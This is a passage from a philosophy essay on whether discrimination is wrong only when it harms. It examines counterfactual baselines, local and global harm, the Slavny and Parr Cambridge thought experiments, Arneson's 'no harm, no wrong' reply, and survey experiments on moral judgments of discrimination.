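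The last two are meant for cases like Nazi University. The lecturer would have fared badly in Germany because others would have persecuted him. Without the persecution in the comparison, he may well have lost something by leaving.

Whether he did depends on the details, and each baseline fails under some small change to the story. In the table, his well-being in America is always 80, and each cell gives his well-being in the situation we compare it with.

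| What awaited him in Germany | Straightforward Account | No-Discrimination Baseline | Ideal Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic persecution, and otherwise a fine career | 10: no harm | 90: harm of 10 | 90: harm of 10 |
| The same, plus a colleague who would have wrecked his career over a private quarrel | 10: no harm | 40: no harm | 90: harm of 10 |
| Antisemitic persecution, and otherwise a duller career than his American one | 10: no harm | 70: no harm | 70: no harm |

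The head of the university does the same thing for the same reason in every row. In the second row, the colleague's spite is wrong but isn't discrimination, so the No-Discrimination Baseline doesn't remove it. In the third, America suits the lecturer better, so nobody else needs to do anything wrong. A natural disaster or an illness that he escaped by leaving would have the same effect. In Slavny and Parr's Cambridge University cases, an official finds equally good places elsewhere for the applicants she rejects, and these cases get around the stricter baselines for a similar reason.

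Elliot's case is similar. The hungry member's rejection isn't discriminatory, so it remains in the No-Discrimination Baseline, and Elliot isn't harmed relative to that baseline. If rejecting an applicant out of hunger is impermissible, the 
rejection is absent from the Ideal Baseline, and Elliot is harmed relative to that one. But suppose the second member is not hungry and rejects Elliot for lacking a qualification the job really requires. Elliot's harm is then zero on all three baselines, although the first member is just as prejudiced as before.

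The stricter baselines can also make the harm too large. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to sell a man a newspaper because he is Jewish. The man buys one next door. A week later, antisemites who have never heard of the shopkeeper burn down the man's house. The actual outcome includes the fire, and the No-Discrimination Baseline doesn't, so the difference between them includes the value of the house. On this measure, the shopkeeper's refusal did the man enormous harm. One could ignore later wrongs unless the act prevented them, but that would still leave the third row of the table unexplained.

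Another possible baseline comes from the definition of discrimination. Sangiuliano notes that we might compare how a woman fares when she loses her job with how she would have fared as a man, which explains how there can be discrimination in a workplace with no men. For the lecturer, we would imagine that he was not Jewish but that the rest of history was the same. He would then have escaped the persecution, so we would be holding the head of the university responsible for what the whole German state did to Jews. This comparison is probably better for finding out why the head acted than for measuring what he did.

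### Other measures of harm

Daniel Immerman's Worse than Nothing Account, one of many other repairs in the literature on harm, changes the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This gives the right answer about the thug, since the victim would have had two good arms if the thug had stayed at home. It seems less useful for Nazi University, where other people would have done the worse thing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, also argue that it faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once.

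Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that the counterfactual account goes wrong by evaluating every act by the same criterion. On Thieme's view, a situation raises questions about what is good for someone, and the relevant alternatives are the available acts that bear directly on those questions. In a hiring case, the relevant alternative to a prejudiced rejection seems to be a fair reading of the application, but we may be choosing that alternative because we already think applicants are owed a fair reading. If so, our judgment that the applicant was harmed depends on a prior judgment that someone wronged her, so it can't explain why we think she was wronged. Hu's objection to the but-for test had the same structure.

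More radical alternatives drop the comparison with what would have happened. On a non-comparative account, which the philosopher Seana Shiffrin has defended, an event harms someone by putting her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or injury. The alternative doesn't matter, so pre-emption and overdetermination no longer cause problems for the measure. Being in pain is enough for the thug's victim to count as harmed.

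But much discrimination leaves people in states that are not bad in themselves. A bank may refuse a rich executive a bonus because she is a woman, and she remains rich, healthy and employed. Her complaint is that she received less than she otherwise would have. The lecturer with a good post in America is not in a bad state either, so the account doesn't even help with the case that was a problem for its rival.

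A before-and-after account, also called a historical account, compares someone's situation after an event with her situation before it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version that combines this baseline with a causal account of harming, and it assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. That assumption could help in overdetermination cases. If an event can cause a loss that would have happened anyway, the employer who fires a woman because of her sex may have harmed her, whatever the higher manager was about to do.

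A before-and-after account of harm has difficulty with hiring. Sasha and Elliot did not have the jobs they applied for, so rejection leaves them no worse off than before. On this account, most racist hiring would do no harm, apart from any distress it caused. Firing a woman would also harm her much more than refusing to hire her, even if she ended up equally poor either way. The counterfactual account handles these ordinary cases well, which is a strong reason to keep it despite its problems with unusual ones.

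### Comparing treatment instead of well-being

Berndt Rasmussen draws roughly this lesson. She keeps the idea that harm is comparative and counterfactual, but adds a second comparison. We compare how well off someone is with how well off she would have been, and also how others treat her with how they would have treated her.

In Elliot's case, one person rejects Elliot out of prejudice and another out of hunger. If the first had set his prejudice aside, only the second would have rejected Elliot. Elliot would still be out of a job and equally well off, but would have been treated better. Similarly, an employer who rejects Sasha for being Jewish treats Sasha worse than one who reads the application fairly, whatever happens to Sasha later.

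This fits how people talk about discrimination, and how at least one legislature has written about it. Under Britain's Equality Act, as Gardner quotes it, the test is whether someone "treats B less favourably" than he treats or would treat others. The wording concerns the treatment itself, so a court doesn't have to decide whether B's life went better in the end.

It is less clear that the result is still an account of harm. According to Sangiuliano, Berndt Rasmussen redescribes being the object of a bad motive or attitude as a "non-welfarist" harm, one that does not consist in lower well-being. Sangiuliano doubts that such harms exist, and if they don't, the proposal looks ad hoc. Here "harm" means a setback to well-being, and in that sense Elliot suffers no further harm from the prejudiced rejection.

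One could reply that philosophers may define "harm" as they choose, and Berndt Rasmussen points out that they have made similar proposals in other debates about it. A more serious problem is how to decide which treatment is worse. If worse treatment is treatment that lowers well-being, Sasha and Elliot are counterexamples again. If it is treatment that shows contempt or unfairness, then the contempt or unfairness seems to explain why the treatment is wrong, and calling it harm adds little. On this second reading, Berndt Rasmussen and the critics of the harm-based account mostly agree about what matters in these cases but disagree about whether to call it harm.

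### A racist killing

Bengtson, in *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, argues that the harm-based account has difficulty even with killing, which seems the least likely place to find discrimination without harm. In his example, Gunner wants to kill someone and sees a Black person and a white person. He shoots the Black person because he believes Black people are morally inferior. The victim dies instantly and painlessly. Nobody else suffers harm, and nobody ever finds out.

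The argument begins from an old puzzle about why death is bad for the person who dies. Dead people no longer exist, so it is hard to see how they can be worse off. Bengtson takes several answers from the philosophy of death and adapts each of them to discrimination:

- *Deprivation.* Death is bad because of the life that the person would otherwise have had. But the victim's life might not have been worth living, or a truck might have killed him moments later.
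- *Decline.* Death is bad when it is a fall from a life that contains good things. Bengtson adapts this to a fall from a life without discrimination, and objects that the victim may have suffered discrimination constantly.
- *Having had too little.* Death is worse for someone whose life has been bad, because he will have had less. In the adapted version, the act harms only people who have already faced discrimination, which leaves out a victim who never had.
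- *Frustrated preferences.* The victim presumably wanted nobody to discriminate against him. But he might, unknown to Gunner, have wanted to die in this way because he was in great pain. This answer also implies that events can harm people after their deaths, which many philosophers dispute.

Bengtson concludes that a defender must either deny that the killing is wrong as discrimination or accept a controversial view about the dead.

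The deprivation answer seems better than he allows. On that answer, death is a huge harm to an ordinary victim with good years ahead, because a shorter life is being compared with a longer one. Nothing has to happen to the victim after death. The truck is another pre-emption case, and the counterfactual account already had trouble with those, so death adds less to the difficulty than the argument implies.

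His example also raises a problem that doesn't depend on any theory of death. Bengtson imagines that Gunner chooses his victim by flipping a coin. That killing would also be wrong, but the racist one seems worse, or wrong in a further way. If the coin picks the same person, the victim loses the same future in both cases, so that loss can't explain why the racist killing is worse. A defender of the harm-based account could look for more harm elsewhere, such as fear among other Black people, but in this case nobody learns of the killing. The defender could also deny that there is any further wrong. The harm explains why the killing is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain what the racism adds.

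### Local and global harm

Many defenders of the harm-based account would say that it is a mistake to focus on overall well-being. The women whom Thomsen's mogul fired immediately got better jobs, so in Sangiuliano's terms they are better off globally, meaning overall. But each suffered a local setback, because she lost a job that was part of her life. Similarly, Gardner says in a footnote that an applicant may be lucky to miss out on a job in a failing business, but "still he missed out on a job."

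If local harm is enough, the lecturer's case is easy to deal with, because he wanted a promotion and the head denied him one. What followed in America made up for that loss but didn't undo it. Slavny and Parr call this a compensated harm, and they take it seriously as a reply to their own objections.

The first problem with the reply is that it may make all discrimination wrong in one respect. Discrimination involves a local disadvantage by definition, so this follows if the disadvantage is a harm and the harm makes the act wrong in one respect. Sangiuliano thinks this may be a flaw, since we wanted to be able to ask whether some discrimination is innocent. A defender could hold that only some local harms, such as humiliation, matter morally, but a victim who never learns the employer's motive may not feel humiliated.

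The philosopher Shu Ishida holds that only global harm makes discrimination wrong, but he also thinks that people reasonably prefer not to suffer discrimination, and that frustrating this preference sets back part of their well-being. Sangiuliano objects that we then need to know why the preference is reasonable. If it is reasonable because discrimination is harmful, the argument is circular, and if it is reasonable for some other reason, that reason explains why discrimination is wrong.

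The local loss is also not always obvious. On his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) discusses a case in which Bob turns down Alice for a job because of her sex, although working for Bob is so terrible that she is better off without it. Pruss asks how missing the job can be a disadvantage. If the salary is terrible too, and the job offers nothing else that Alice would want or that would do her any good, she has lost only the option of taking it.

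Whether losing an unwanted option is a harm depends on what well-being consists in. If harm consists in frustrated preferences, and Alice has no preference for the job, she isn't harmed. Other theories of well-being count more losses as harms. Slavny and Parr describe Diane, who spends ten years on a brilliant book of moral philosophy, reads Nietzsche, decides that it was all a waste of time and stops caring about publishing it. A colleague is about to publish the manuscript when another colleague destroys it. Diane never finds out and wouldn't mind if she did. The destruction arguably still harms her, because it prevents a great achievement of hers.

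If someone can suffer a harm that she neither notices nor minds, perhaps an insult to her dignity is such a harm, or a denial that she is other people's equal. All wrongful discrimination might then be harmful. Slavny and Parr object that Diane loses an achievement, and that it takes further argument to show that an unnoticed insult is the same kind of loss. They also object that such a broad idea of harm would include nearly everything that rival accounts consider wrong with discrimination, and so "addresses opposing views simply by colonising them."

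The second objection shows that the broad view would make the claim that harm is necessary uninformative on a central question. Anyone who said that contempt makes discrimination wrong could keep saying so and add that contempt is a harm. Even if harm were necessary for discrimination, we couldn't conclude that discrimination must affect how someone's life goes. The broad view could still be correct, so the objection doesn't refute it.

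### Must discrimination disadvantage anyone?

Even if some disadvantages are harmless, discrimination might always involve a disadvantage. Gardner thinks this is true of discriminating *against* someone, though not of discriminating as such. In his example of the extra day off, for instance, the employer does not discriminate against the worker who gets it. Lippert-Rasmussen agrees about discrimination against people, which he says "simply is disadvantageous differential treatment". The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is looser and requires "some kind of disadvantage, harm, or wrong". Because "wrong" is on that list, an act could qualify by wronging someone without disadvantaging her.

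"Disadvantage" can mean being worse off than other people or being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Knight, in *The Injustice of Discrimination*, distinguishes these as comparative and absolute disadvantage. He argues that an account of unjust discrimination based on either alone overlooks some cases, and he finds a combination of the two promising. The difference matters when one person gains and nobody else loses anything. If a company gives each of its men a gift that it would otherwise have thrown away, the women are worse off than the men but no worse off than they would have been without the gifts.

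The philosopher Oscar Horta doubts that discrimination requires disadvantage. As Sangiuliano reports, one ground for doubt is that a person might hold a discriminatory belief about someone and never act on it. One could reply that the belief makes him more likely to treat her badly and that this risk is already a disadvantage, but that seems strained, because a dying man who silently forms a low opinion of his nurse because of her race puts her at no risk. It might be better to reply that he thinks badly of her but doesn't discriminate against her, since discriminating means treating someone in some way and he only holds a belief. The example would then not count against the claim that discrimination requires disadvantage.

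Wodak (2025), in *Discrimination & Disadvantage*, challenges the link between discrimination and disadvantage with cases from the opioid epidemic. To construct a similar case, suppose that a doctor gives Black patients fewer opioid painkillers than white patients because he believes a stereotype about how they feel pain, and that some of them avoid addiction as a result. He seems to have discriminated against them, even though they may be better off. Their untreated pain could still count as a local disadvantage, but we can suppose that for some of them another drug would have worked just as well.

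Wodak also points out that philosophers rely on disadvantage to explain both why treating two people differently is discrimination against one of them and not the other, and what direct and indirect discrimination have in common. If the doctor discriminates against his Black patients even though his white patients fare worse, something else must explain whom he discriminates against. His low regard for Black patients' pain is an obvious candidate, but it would be harder to explain indirect discrimination that way, since it can result from a neutral rule that nobody adopted out of low regard for anyone.

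Policies that restrict people for their own good are a better test than unspoken beliefs, because they clearly involve treatment. Sangiuliano's example is a ban on women in a job that people consider dangerous. Suppose the job really is dangerous, the ban keeps many women from injury, and they find equally good work elsewhere. The ban may leave women better off, but it treats them differently because they are women, and few people would hesitate to call it sex discrimination.

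Those who think disadvantage is necessary can answer that the ban takes away women's authority over a decision that is theirs to make, which is a local disadvantage even for women who gain overall. This answer is much more convincing than the one about risk. An adult who is not allowed to choose her own work has lost something that most people value, and on many theories of well-being that loss would be a harm. It would not be a harm on a theory based only on pleasant experiences, at least for a woman who never wanted the job and never thinks about the ban.

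In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) argue that such policies are wrong in one respect because they are disrespectful, rather than because of that loss. According to the abstract on Aarhus University's website, these policies are disrespectful because they selectively neglect or deny "some people's moral power over their own good", even if they benefit the people they interfere with. They add that such policies sometimes also fail to respect the people they leave alone. For example, a ban that protects only women could suggest that injuries to men matter less.

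So the ban probably doesn't show that discrimination can occur without any disadvantage. If merely losing a say over one's own life counts as a disadvantage, then disadvantage may well be necessary for discrimination, but that gives little support to the idea that discrimination must make anyone's life go worse.

### How much depends on the baseline

Whether the head harmed the lecturer depends on whether we compare his life in America with the life he would have had in Germany as it was, in a Germany without antisemitism, or in a Germany where everyone behaved decently. Someone who reports that he suffered no harm has chosen one of these baselines, and someone else could reasonably choose another.

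Leila's case is different if she had already accepted a better job and would have declined the interview. Removing other people's discrimination or other wrongs makes no difference, provided that nobody wrongs her later, so she is no worse off overall on any of the three baselines. To find a harm, we have to count the invitation as a good in itself, or count a local loss that left her no worse off overall.

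The alternative may also be indefinite. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, as our best physics suggests, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals there is no fact about how much harm any event does. Its value for a person would range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The only way to avoid this is to adopt a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical possibilities. Most people ignore these without thinking when they say that an applicant would have got the job.

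Shortlisting involves a more ordinary form of uncertainty. Suppose ten people are interviewed for each job, with equal chances, so a fair shortlist would have given Leila one chance in ten. If getting the job would have raised her well-being by 15, her expected loss is 1.5. But the Straightforward Account measures what she would actually have gained. If the employer would have hired someone else after the interviews, she lost nothing by being rejected, unless the interview itself was worth something to her.

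Suppose that models at a hundred employers each reject one applicant like Leila because of a name. About ten of the applicants would otherwise have got the job. The other ninety lost only a chance at a job they would not have got anyway. On the Straightforward Account, most of those ninety suffered no harm, although the models treated all hundred applicants the same way. All hundred suffered a harm only if the lost chance itself counts as one.

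## Whether discrimination can be wrong when nobody is harmed

Most of the ninety applicants who would not have got the job anyway lost nothing when a model rejected them for their names. If discrimination is wrong only because it makes people worse off, they seem to have no complaint. Some philosophers accept conclusions like this. Others think such cases show that something besides harm can make discrimination wrong. Philosophers have mostly argued the question using invented cases, removing one possible harm after another to see whether the act still seems wrong.

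### What speaks for the harm-based account

In Lippert-Rasmussen's version, wrongful discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative situation. Harm creates a presumption that the act is wrong, but that presumption can fail, as it may for the well-off candidate who loses an unfair advantage. The people made worse off need not include the person the discriminator singled out. If a shopkeeper's refusal to serve a man does not harm him but frightens his neighbours, their fear counts as harm. In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr doubt that counting harm to others helps this account much, because it seems to imply that the shopkeeper wronged the neighbours and not the man.

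Lippert-Rasmussen also gives some harms more weight than others. His theory of value is desert-prioritarian, which means, roughly, that a loss matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be. This would explain why it seems worse to reject a job applicant from a poor minority than one from a rich majority, even if both miss out on the same job.

The account has several advantages. It relies on a kind of wrong that nearly everyone recognises. Thomsen (2023) points out in *No Disrespect* that even philosophers who think disrespect makes discrimination wrong tend to agree that harm does too. The account also explains why some discrimination is worse than others, since losing a career is a greater harm than having to buy a newspaper next door. It implies that a neutral rule that keeps women out of work can be wrong even if nobody adopted it out of ill will.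 And it doesn't require consequentialism, the view that we should always do whatever has the best results overall. As Sangiuliano notes, the harm might instead violate a right of the victim that limits what others may do for the general good.

On this account, a discriminator's thoughts cannot make an act wrong by themselves. A hateful motive matters only if it makes things worse for somebody. Slavny and Parr call such views exclusively consequence-focused and think they are all mistaken.

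### Helen at Cambridge

The head of a German university discriminated against a Jewish lecturer and so drove him to America, where he had a better life. This case is a problem for the harm-based account, but its defenders have several replies. They can say that the lecturer's good fortune was a coincidence and judge the act by what the head believed, or had reason to believe, would happen. By that standard he acted wrongly, because he had every reason to expect that he was harming the lecturer. They can also say that the act belonged to a practice that did Jews enormous harm. Richard Arneson argues that someone who discriminates helps to maintain a vicious hierarchy, and each act may also encourage other people to discriminate. Or they can change the baseline for measuring harm, so that the comparison leaves out the persecution that the lecturer escaped.

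Slavny and Parr designed a case, Cambridge University, to avoid all of these replies. Helen is an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around students with dark skin, so she rejects their applications. But she has read Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal* and believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get each of them a place at Oxford. These places are extra, so nobody else loses out, and the applicants like the two universities equally.

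Helen would not have rejected anyone she couldn't place at Oxford, so the outcome doesn't depend on luck. Changing the baseline doesn't help either, since nobody else was about to wrong the applicants. As for the harmful practice, Slavny and Parr suppose that Helen hides what she is doing, so she sets nobody a bad example. People even think of her as a champion of racial equality and attribute the lack of dark-skinned students at Cambridge to other causes.

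Thomsen thinks Helen may still do harm. A Cambridge with only light-skinned students and an Oxford with only dark-skinned ones would probably deepen racial divisions, however good the teaching at both. He allows that we can avoid this problem by supposing that dark-skinned students would otherwise have been overrepresented at Cambridge and underrepresented at Oxford. The risk that applicants will guess Helen's motive and feel humiliated is harder to remove. She would have to deceive them, and then we might be objecting to the deception rather than to the discrimination.

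These complaints about the details are fair, but the appeal to a harmful practice has a more general weakness. One person may contribute so little to a nationwide pattern that, as Sangiuliano says, the harm would occur even if that person refrained. It would be strange if that small contribution were all that was wrong with an ordinary sexist dismissal whose victim happened to find better work. The appeal also assumes that individuals are responsible for unjust social patterns, but some philosophers assign that responsibility mainly to the state.

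A better reply is that Helen does harm the applicants in one respect, by depriving them of a place at Cambridge, and then makes up for it with a place at Oxford. This reply fails if harm consists in frustrated preferences, because the applicants didn't mind which university they went to. But on other theories of well-being, losing the Cambridge place may still be a harm whatever they preferred, even though the Oxford place makes up for it.

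### Cases with nothing to compensate

To answer this, Slavny and Parr removed the loss. In Cambridge University 2, Helen no longer rejects anybody. She just gives the dark-skinned applicants the option of going to Oxford as well, so that some of them will go there. The paper adds two cases from outside university admissions:

- *Capricious Teacher.* A disaffected teacher gives students detentions they don't deserve. She spares those from ethnic minorities, because she prefers to avoid their company.
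- *Racist Voter.* The staff of a firm vote on whether to appoint an applicant. One man votes against her because of her skin colour, although he knows that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

The spared students and the new employee have lost nothing, so there is nothing to compensate them for. The voter knew that his vote would change nothing, so he did not put the applicant at risk, even though a vote against someone usually makes her less likely to get the job.

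Of these cases, Capricious Teacher seems the least useful. The teacher clearly harms the students she keeps in detention, and a harm theorist can condemn her for that. Slavny and Parr's conclusion requires that she also wrongs the students she lets go home, which is much less obvious.

It is also unclear whether Helen still discriminates *against* anyone. By the generic definition, discriminating against someone involves disadvantaging them. Thomsen raises this question about Cambridge University 3, which is the same as the second version except that the applicants prefer Oxford. By his definition, Helen then discriminates in favour of dark-skinned applicants. He considers this only a matter of terminology, since he sees no moral difference between discriminating for and against people.

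For Slavny and Parr, though, the point may be about more than terminology. They respond to the claim of local harm by removing every local loss from the case, but this can also remove the disadvantage that made the act discrimination against somebody. They need a disadvantage that isn't a harm even locally. Racist Voter may provide one, because the man treats the applicant worse than he would treat a white applicant, yet she loses nothing. The version of Leila's case in which she had already taken a better job may provide another, at least if an interview she would have declined was worth nothing to her.

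In Cambridge University 3, unlike the other versions, Helen's interference leaves the applicants better off. Slavny and Parr think she still acts wrongly, most clearly when the benefit is slight. They are less certain about large benefits, and leave open the possibility that if an officer at a much lower-ranked university got applicants into Oxford for the same racist reason, the applicants' gain would defeat the wrong.

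### Counting an affront to dignity as a harm

A defender of the harm-based account could still argue that the voter harms the applicant by affronting her dignity or denying that she is his equal, even if she doesn't know or mind.

Slavny and Parr doubt that an unnoticed insult is a loss like the loss of Diane's manuscript. They also describe a racist millionaire who decides to give some money away. He picks names at random from the phone book and discards any that he dislikes on racist grounds. They think he affronts the people whose names he discards but doesn't harm them, unless we adopt an implausible baseline for harm.

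That last claim seems wrong. If the millionaire had not thrown out a man's name, the man would have received the money, so on the ordinary counterfactual comparison he is worse off by the value of the gift. Thomsen makes the same objection. The man is no worse off than he was before, or than he would have been if the millionaire had given nothing away, but those are not the usual baselines for harm.

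Their other objection, that so broad an idea of harm absorbs the rival accounts, doesn't depend on the millionaire example. Racist Voter would not refute the claim that discrimination is wrong only when it is harmful, but only because the voter's contempt would count as a harm.

Widening the meaning of "harm" also makes the harm-based account less appealing. The account was attractive because everybody already agrees that it is bad to make someone's life go worse. A defender who counts an unnoticed and ineffective vote as harm can't rely on that agreement, because not everybody agrees that such a vote makes someone's life go worse.

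None of this proves that an affront to dignity can't be a harm. Perhaps being regarded as an equal is part of living well, even if one never finds out what others think. Someone could legitimately hold this view if they had independent reasons for it and applied it outside discrimination too. But they would need to give those reasons, and it wouldn't be enough to say that the voter would otherwise have done nothing wrong.

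### Bad people who do nothing wrong

The boldest reply is that Helen and the voter do nothing wrong. They are racists, and we rightly think badly of them, but an act can be permissible even if a bad person does it for a bad reason. Lippert-Rasmussen and Arneson have both suggested replies along these lines, and Arneson sums up his view as "no harm, no wrong". He imagines standing on a busy pavement in a rage, sticking pins into a Justin Bieber doll while knowing that this can't hurt Bieber. He says this may be stupid, but calling it morally wrong would be a stretch.

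Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees with Arneson about the doll. He argues that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if the act has some chance of affecting its target, though the effect need not be harmful. In an example he adapts from Arneson, Marta, a Hispanic woman, applies to law firms. One firm's hiring committee accepts her application, but its members don't want Hispanic colleagues, so they quietly arrange a better offer from the firm she likes most. Marta, who doesn't know their motives, is grateful. Parr can hold that only the committee did wrong, because its plan affected Marta, while the pins didn't affect Bieber.

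Parr counts any of three kinds of probability as enough: the agent believes the act might affect its target, the evidence suggests that it might, or there is a real chance that it will. To show that the real chance can't be all that matters, he supposes that the committee plans to discriminate against Marta only if the sun shines on the day they read her application. That day, it rains. If the weather is deterministic, there was never any real chance that they would carry out the plan, yet Parr thinks they wronged her. That is hard to accept, since the committee in this version only formed a plan and then dropped it.

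Parr's condition also creates a problem for Racist Voter. The man knows that his vote won't affect the result, the evidence supports him, and he turns out to be right. On any of the three kinds of probability, his vote had no chance of affecting the applicant, unless having someone vote against her counts as an effect. So Parr seems to have given up one of the best cases from the earlier paper to answer Arneson.

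Philosophers have long disputed whether intentions can make an act impermissible, and not only in cases of discrimination. Slavny and Parr think it would be odd if intentions mattered elsewhere but not in discrimination. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that intentions are generally irrelevant to permissibility but allows that it may be permissible to withhold a benefit from someone and yet impermissible to do so because one considers her race inferior.

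If intentions never matter, other cases become hard to explain. Suppose a gang will kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, and she robs it, but only for the thrill. Or suppose two men separately poison a third. One dose kills painfully and two doses kill quickly, so the second poisoner spares the victim a painful death, although he only wanted to kill him. Slavny and Parr think that the robber and the second poisoner both act impermissibly, and that anyone who excuses Helen must excuse them too.

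Other examples suggest, however, that a bad reason doesn't always make an act wrong. Someone who pulls a child out of a river only to get into the newspapers has a bad reason, but surely does the right thing. Thomsen describes a student, Adam, who is deciding whether to invite Fatima and Christopher to a study group. Adam gives less weight to the good it would do Fatima because she is Arabic. But he also enjoys the company of Arabic people, and the two tendencies cancel out exactly, so he invites both. Thomsen sees nothing wrong with the invitation, though there is something wrong with how Adam thinks.

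The example of Adam is persuasive, but he treats Fatima no worse than he treats Christopher, so he doesn't discriminate against her. The example shows that a disrespectful thought need not make an otherwise good act wrong. A harm theorist must also claim that such a thought never affects whether an act is wrong, even when someone acts on it by treating a person worse.

### Helen's duties to her employer

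We might also agree that Helen acts wrongly but deny that the wrong has to do with discrimination. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman discusses an official who turns people away because their names begin with A. She thinks the official discriminates and acts wrongly, but that this isn't wrongful discrimination, because he has only exceeded his authority or broken a promise about how he would do his job. Similarly, Helen may only have misused her position.

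Slavny and Parr answer that Hellman's official doesn't think any less of people called Anna, whereas Helen acts on racial prejudice. The millionaire seems to act wrongly even though he has no employer. Even if Helen breaks a promise to Cambridge, that would explain only why the university has a complaint, not why the applicants do.

If the millionaire's discrimination does harm people, we can learn little from his case about whether harmless discrimination is wrong. Thomsen also rejects the suggestion that it is enough for Helen to have committed two wrongs at once. If a breach of duty alone would make us uneasy about her, our unease is not evidence of a second wrong. He suspects we would be nearly as troubled if she avoided people whose names began with a consonant.

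In Cambridge University 4, Thomsen changes Helen's motive. She now has no racial prejudice and cares as much about dark-skinned students as about anyone else. She makes them the same offers as before, but because she got drunk and bet her friends that she could rig admissions by race without getting caught. Thomsen finds this about as objectionable as the prejudiced version, and concludes that prejudice does not explain why the act seemed wrong.

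Other readers may not share that reaction. Even if they do, it is stronger evidence against one explanation of why harmless discrimination is wrong than it is for the harm-based account. If Helen wrongs the applicants by sorting them by race for a bet, she wrongs them without harming them. The harm theorist has to say that she wrongs only her employer, or that we are again judging her character.

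### Ishida's preference and Arneson's rule

Ishida replies that harmless discrimination frustrates a reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination. This explains these cases better than an appeal to lost jobs or places does. The applicant in Racist Voter got the job, but presumably she would have preferred that nobody vote against her because of her skin color. Besides the worry about circularity, however, the reply must also account for a person who has no such preference. An applicant might care only about getting the job and not about what her future colleagues think. If the vote wrongs her as much as it would wrong anyone else, a frustrated preference can't be the reason it wrongs her.

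According to Sangiuliano, Arneson suggests instead that discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a social rule that we ought to teach and uphold, since general obedience to the rule reduces harm. The rule forbids some harmless acts. But people who decided case by case whether their own discrimination was harmless would often get it wrong, so a rule with no exceptions may prevent more harm.

This view fits the case of the hundred employers well. Nobody can tell in advance which ten of the hundred applicants would have got the job without discrimination, so a rule that protected only those ten would be useless. A rule against rejecting anyone because of their name protects those ten by protecting everyone. According to Arneson, an employer who breaks this rule acts wrongly even if the applicant would not have got the job anyway.

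This explanation fits Helen's case less well, because she has made sure that nobody loses anything. If the point of the rule is to prevent harm, it is hard to explain why she should obey it when she knows that obeying will prevent none. Philosophers have long made this objection to rule-based versions of consequentialism. Defenders have answers, such as that we do better to train people who won't even consider exceptions. The rule may also explain why Helen acts wrongly without explaining the applicants' complaint, since they seem to have a grievance of their own, beyond the one that any member of society has against a rule-breaker.

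A more modest version concerns only the law. A legislature could ban all discrimination by employers because most of it is harmful and courts would struggle to identify the exceptions. That is a sensible reason for a broad law, but it no longer explains why discrimination is wrong, so someone who thinks contempt makes it wrong can accept it too.

### When there is harm, but it isn't the whole explanation

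If harmless discrimination is sometimes wrong, then harm can't explain every case of wrongful discrimination. Slavny and Parr call this the explanation objection, to distinguish it from the conditions objection, that harm isn't necessary for discrimination to be wrong. A defender of the harm-based account could concede that something else makes harmless discrimination wrong, but still hold that harm alone makes harmful discrimination wrong.

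Slavny and Parr don't think the compromise works. They imagine that Helen rejects the dark-skinned applicants without finding them places at Oxford, so the applicants miss out on a good education. This is worse than what she did before. But whatever made her original conduct wrong is presumably still present, so the harm is only part of the explanation. It would be odd if her racism made the act wrong when she arranged places at Oxford but stopped mattering when she didn't.

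They add that we can tell that Helen acts wrongly without working out the consequences. They expect that many people, told what she did and that it might or might not have done any harm, would still say it was wrong. This is weaker evidence, because we can also tell that driving home drunk is wrong before we know whether the driver hit anyone, and the risk of harm plainly explains why. A harm theorist who judges acts by what the agent had reason to expect could say the same about Helen, unless we know for certain that she would harm nobody.

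The argument about Helen's original conduct also works only for people who already agree that she acted wrongly in the harmless version. That limitation doesn't apply to comparisons between equally harmful acts, such as the mogul's dismissals and dismissals by lottery, or the racist killing in *Is Discrimination Harmful?* and the one decided by a coin. Anyone who thinks the mogul and the racist killer did something worse must attribute part of the wrong to something other than the harm.

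Slavny and Parr therefore keep harm as one factor alongside the discriminator's reasons. They admit this is only the outline of a theory, since they have not said what respecting someone's equal status means.

### What ordinary people think

This debate depends heavily on readers' reactions to cases, so it matters whether other people react as philosophers do. Both sides have claimed that ordinary opinion supports them. *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?* (Hallsson, Pedersen, Albertsen and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023) tested this with a vignette experiment, in which participants judge short stories that differ only in details the researchers have chosen to vary. *Highlights 2023*, a report from the Danish discrimination research centre CEPDISC, calls it the first study of its kind.

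The participants' judgments indicated that both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. Hallsson and his co-authors, who include the harm-based account's best-known defender, take this as some support for a pluralist view over any view that allows only one. The finding fits Slavny and Parr's conclusion well, but it doesn't rule out Arneson's reply, because people who read about a disrespectful employer may think worse of him and let that affect their judgment of his act. It also leaves open how strongly people would condemn an act like Helen's, which harms nobody.

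In a later preregistered experiment, reported in *Moral Judgments of Discrimination*, Hallsson and Hvid asked 1,019 people to judge cases of sex discrimination at work. They varied how much disrespect the act expressed and how disrespectful the discriminator's own deliberation was. Participants of every political affiliation responded to what the act expressed, but only Republicans and Independents responded to the difference between high and low disrespect in the deliberation.

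This result fits poorly with Slavny and Parr's view that discrimination is wrong because of how the discriminator deliberates. Democrats may have condemned the discrimination so strongly in every version that the employer's reasoning could add little to their condemnation, in which case the result is weaker evidence of what they think makes it wrong. But Helen hides her motives from everyone, so her act expresses very little. If many people respond mainly to what an act expresses, fewer of them may condemn her than Slavny and Parr expect.

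## What could make discrimination wrong other than harm

If Helen wrongs the applicants she steers away from Cambridge without harming them, something other than harm must make her act wrong. Philosophers have looked for it in how a discriminator thinks about people, in what the act expresses about them, and in whether it makes some people the inferiors of others. Few of them think harm is irrelevant. Thomsen notes that the most defensible disrespect account claims only that disrespect is enough to make discrimination wrong in one respect, so harm could be enough too.

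### Beliefs about moral worth

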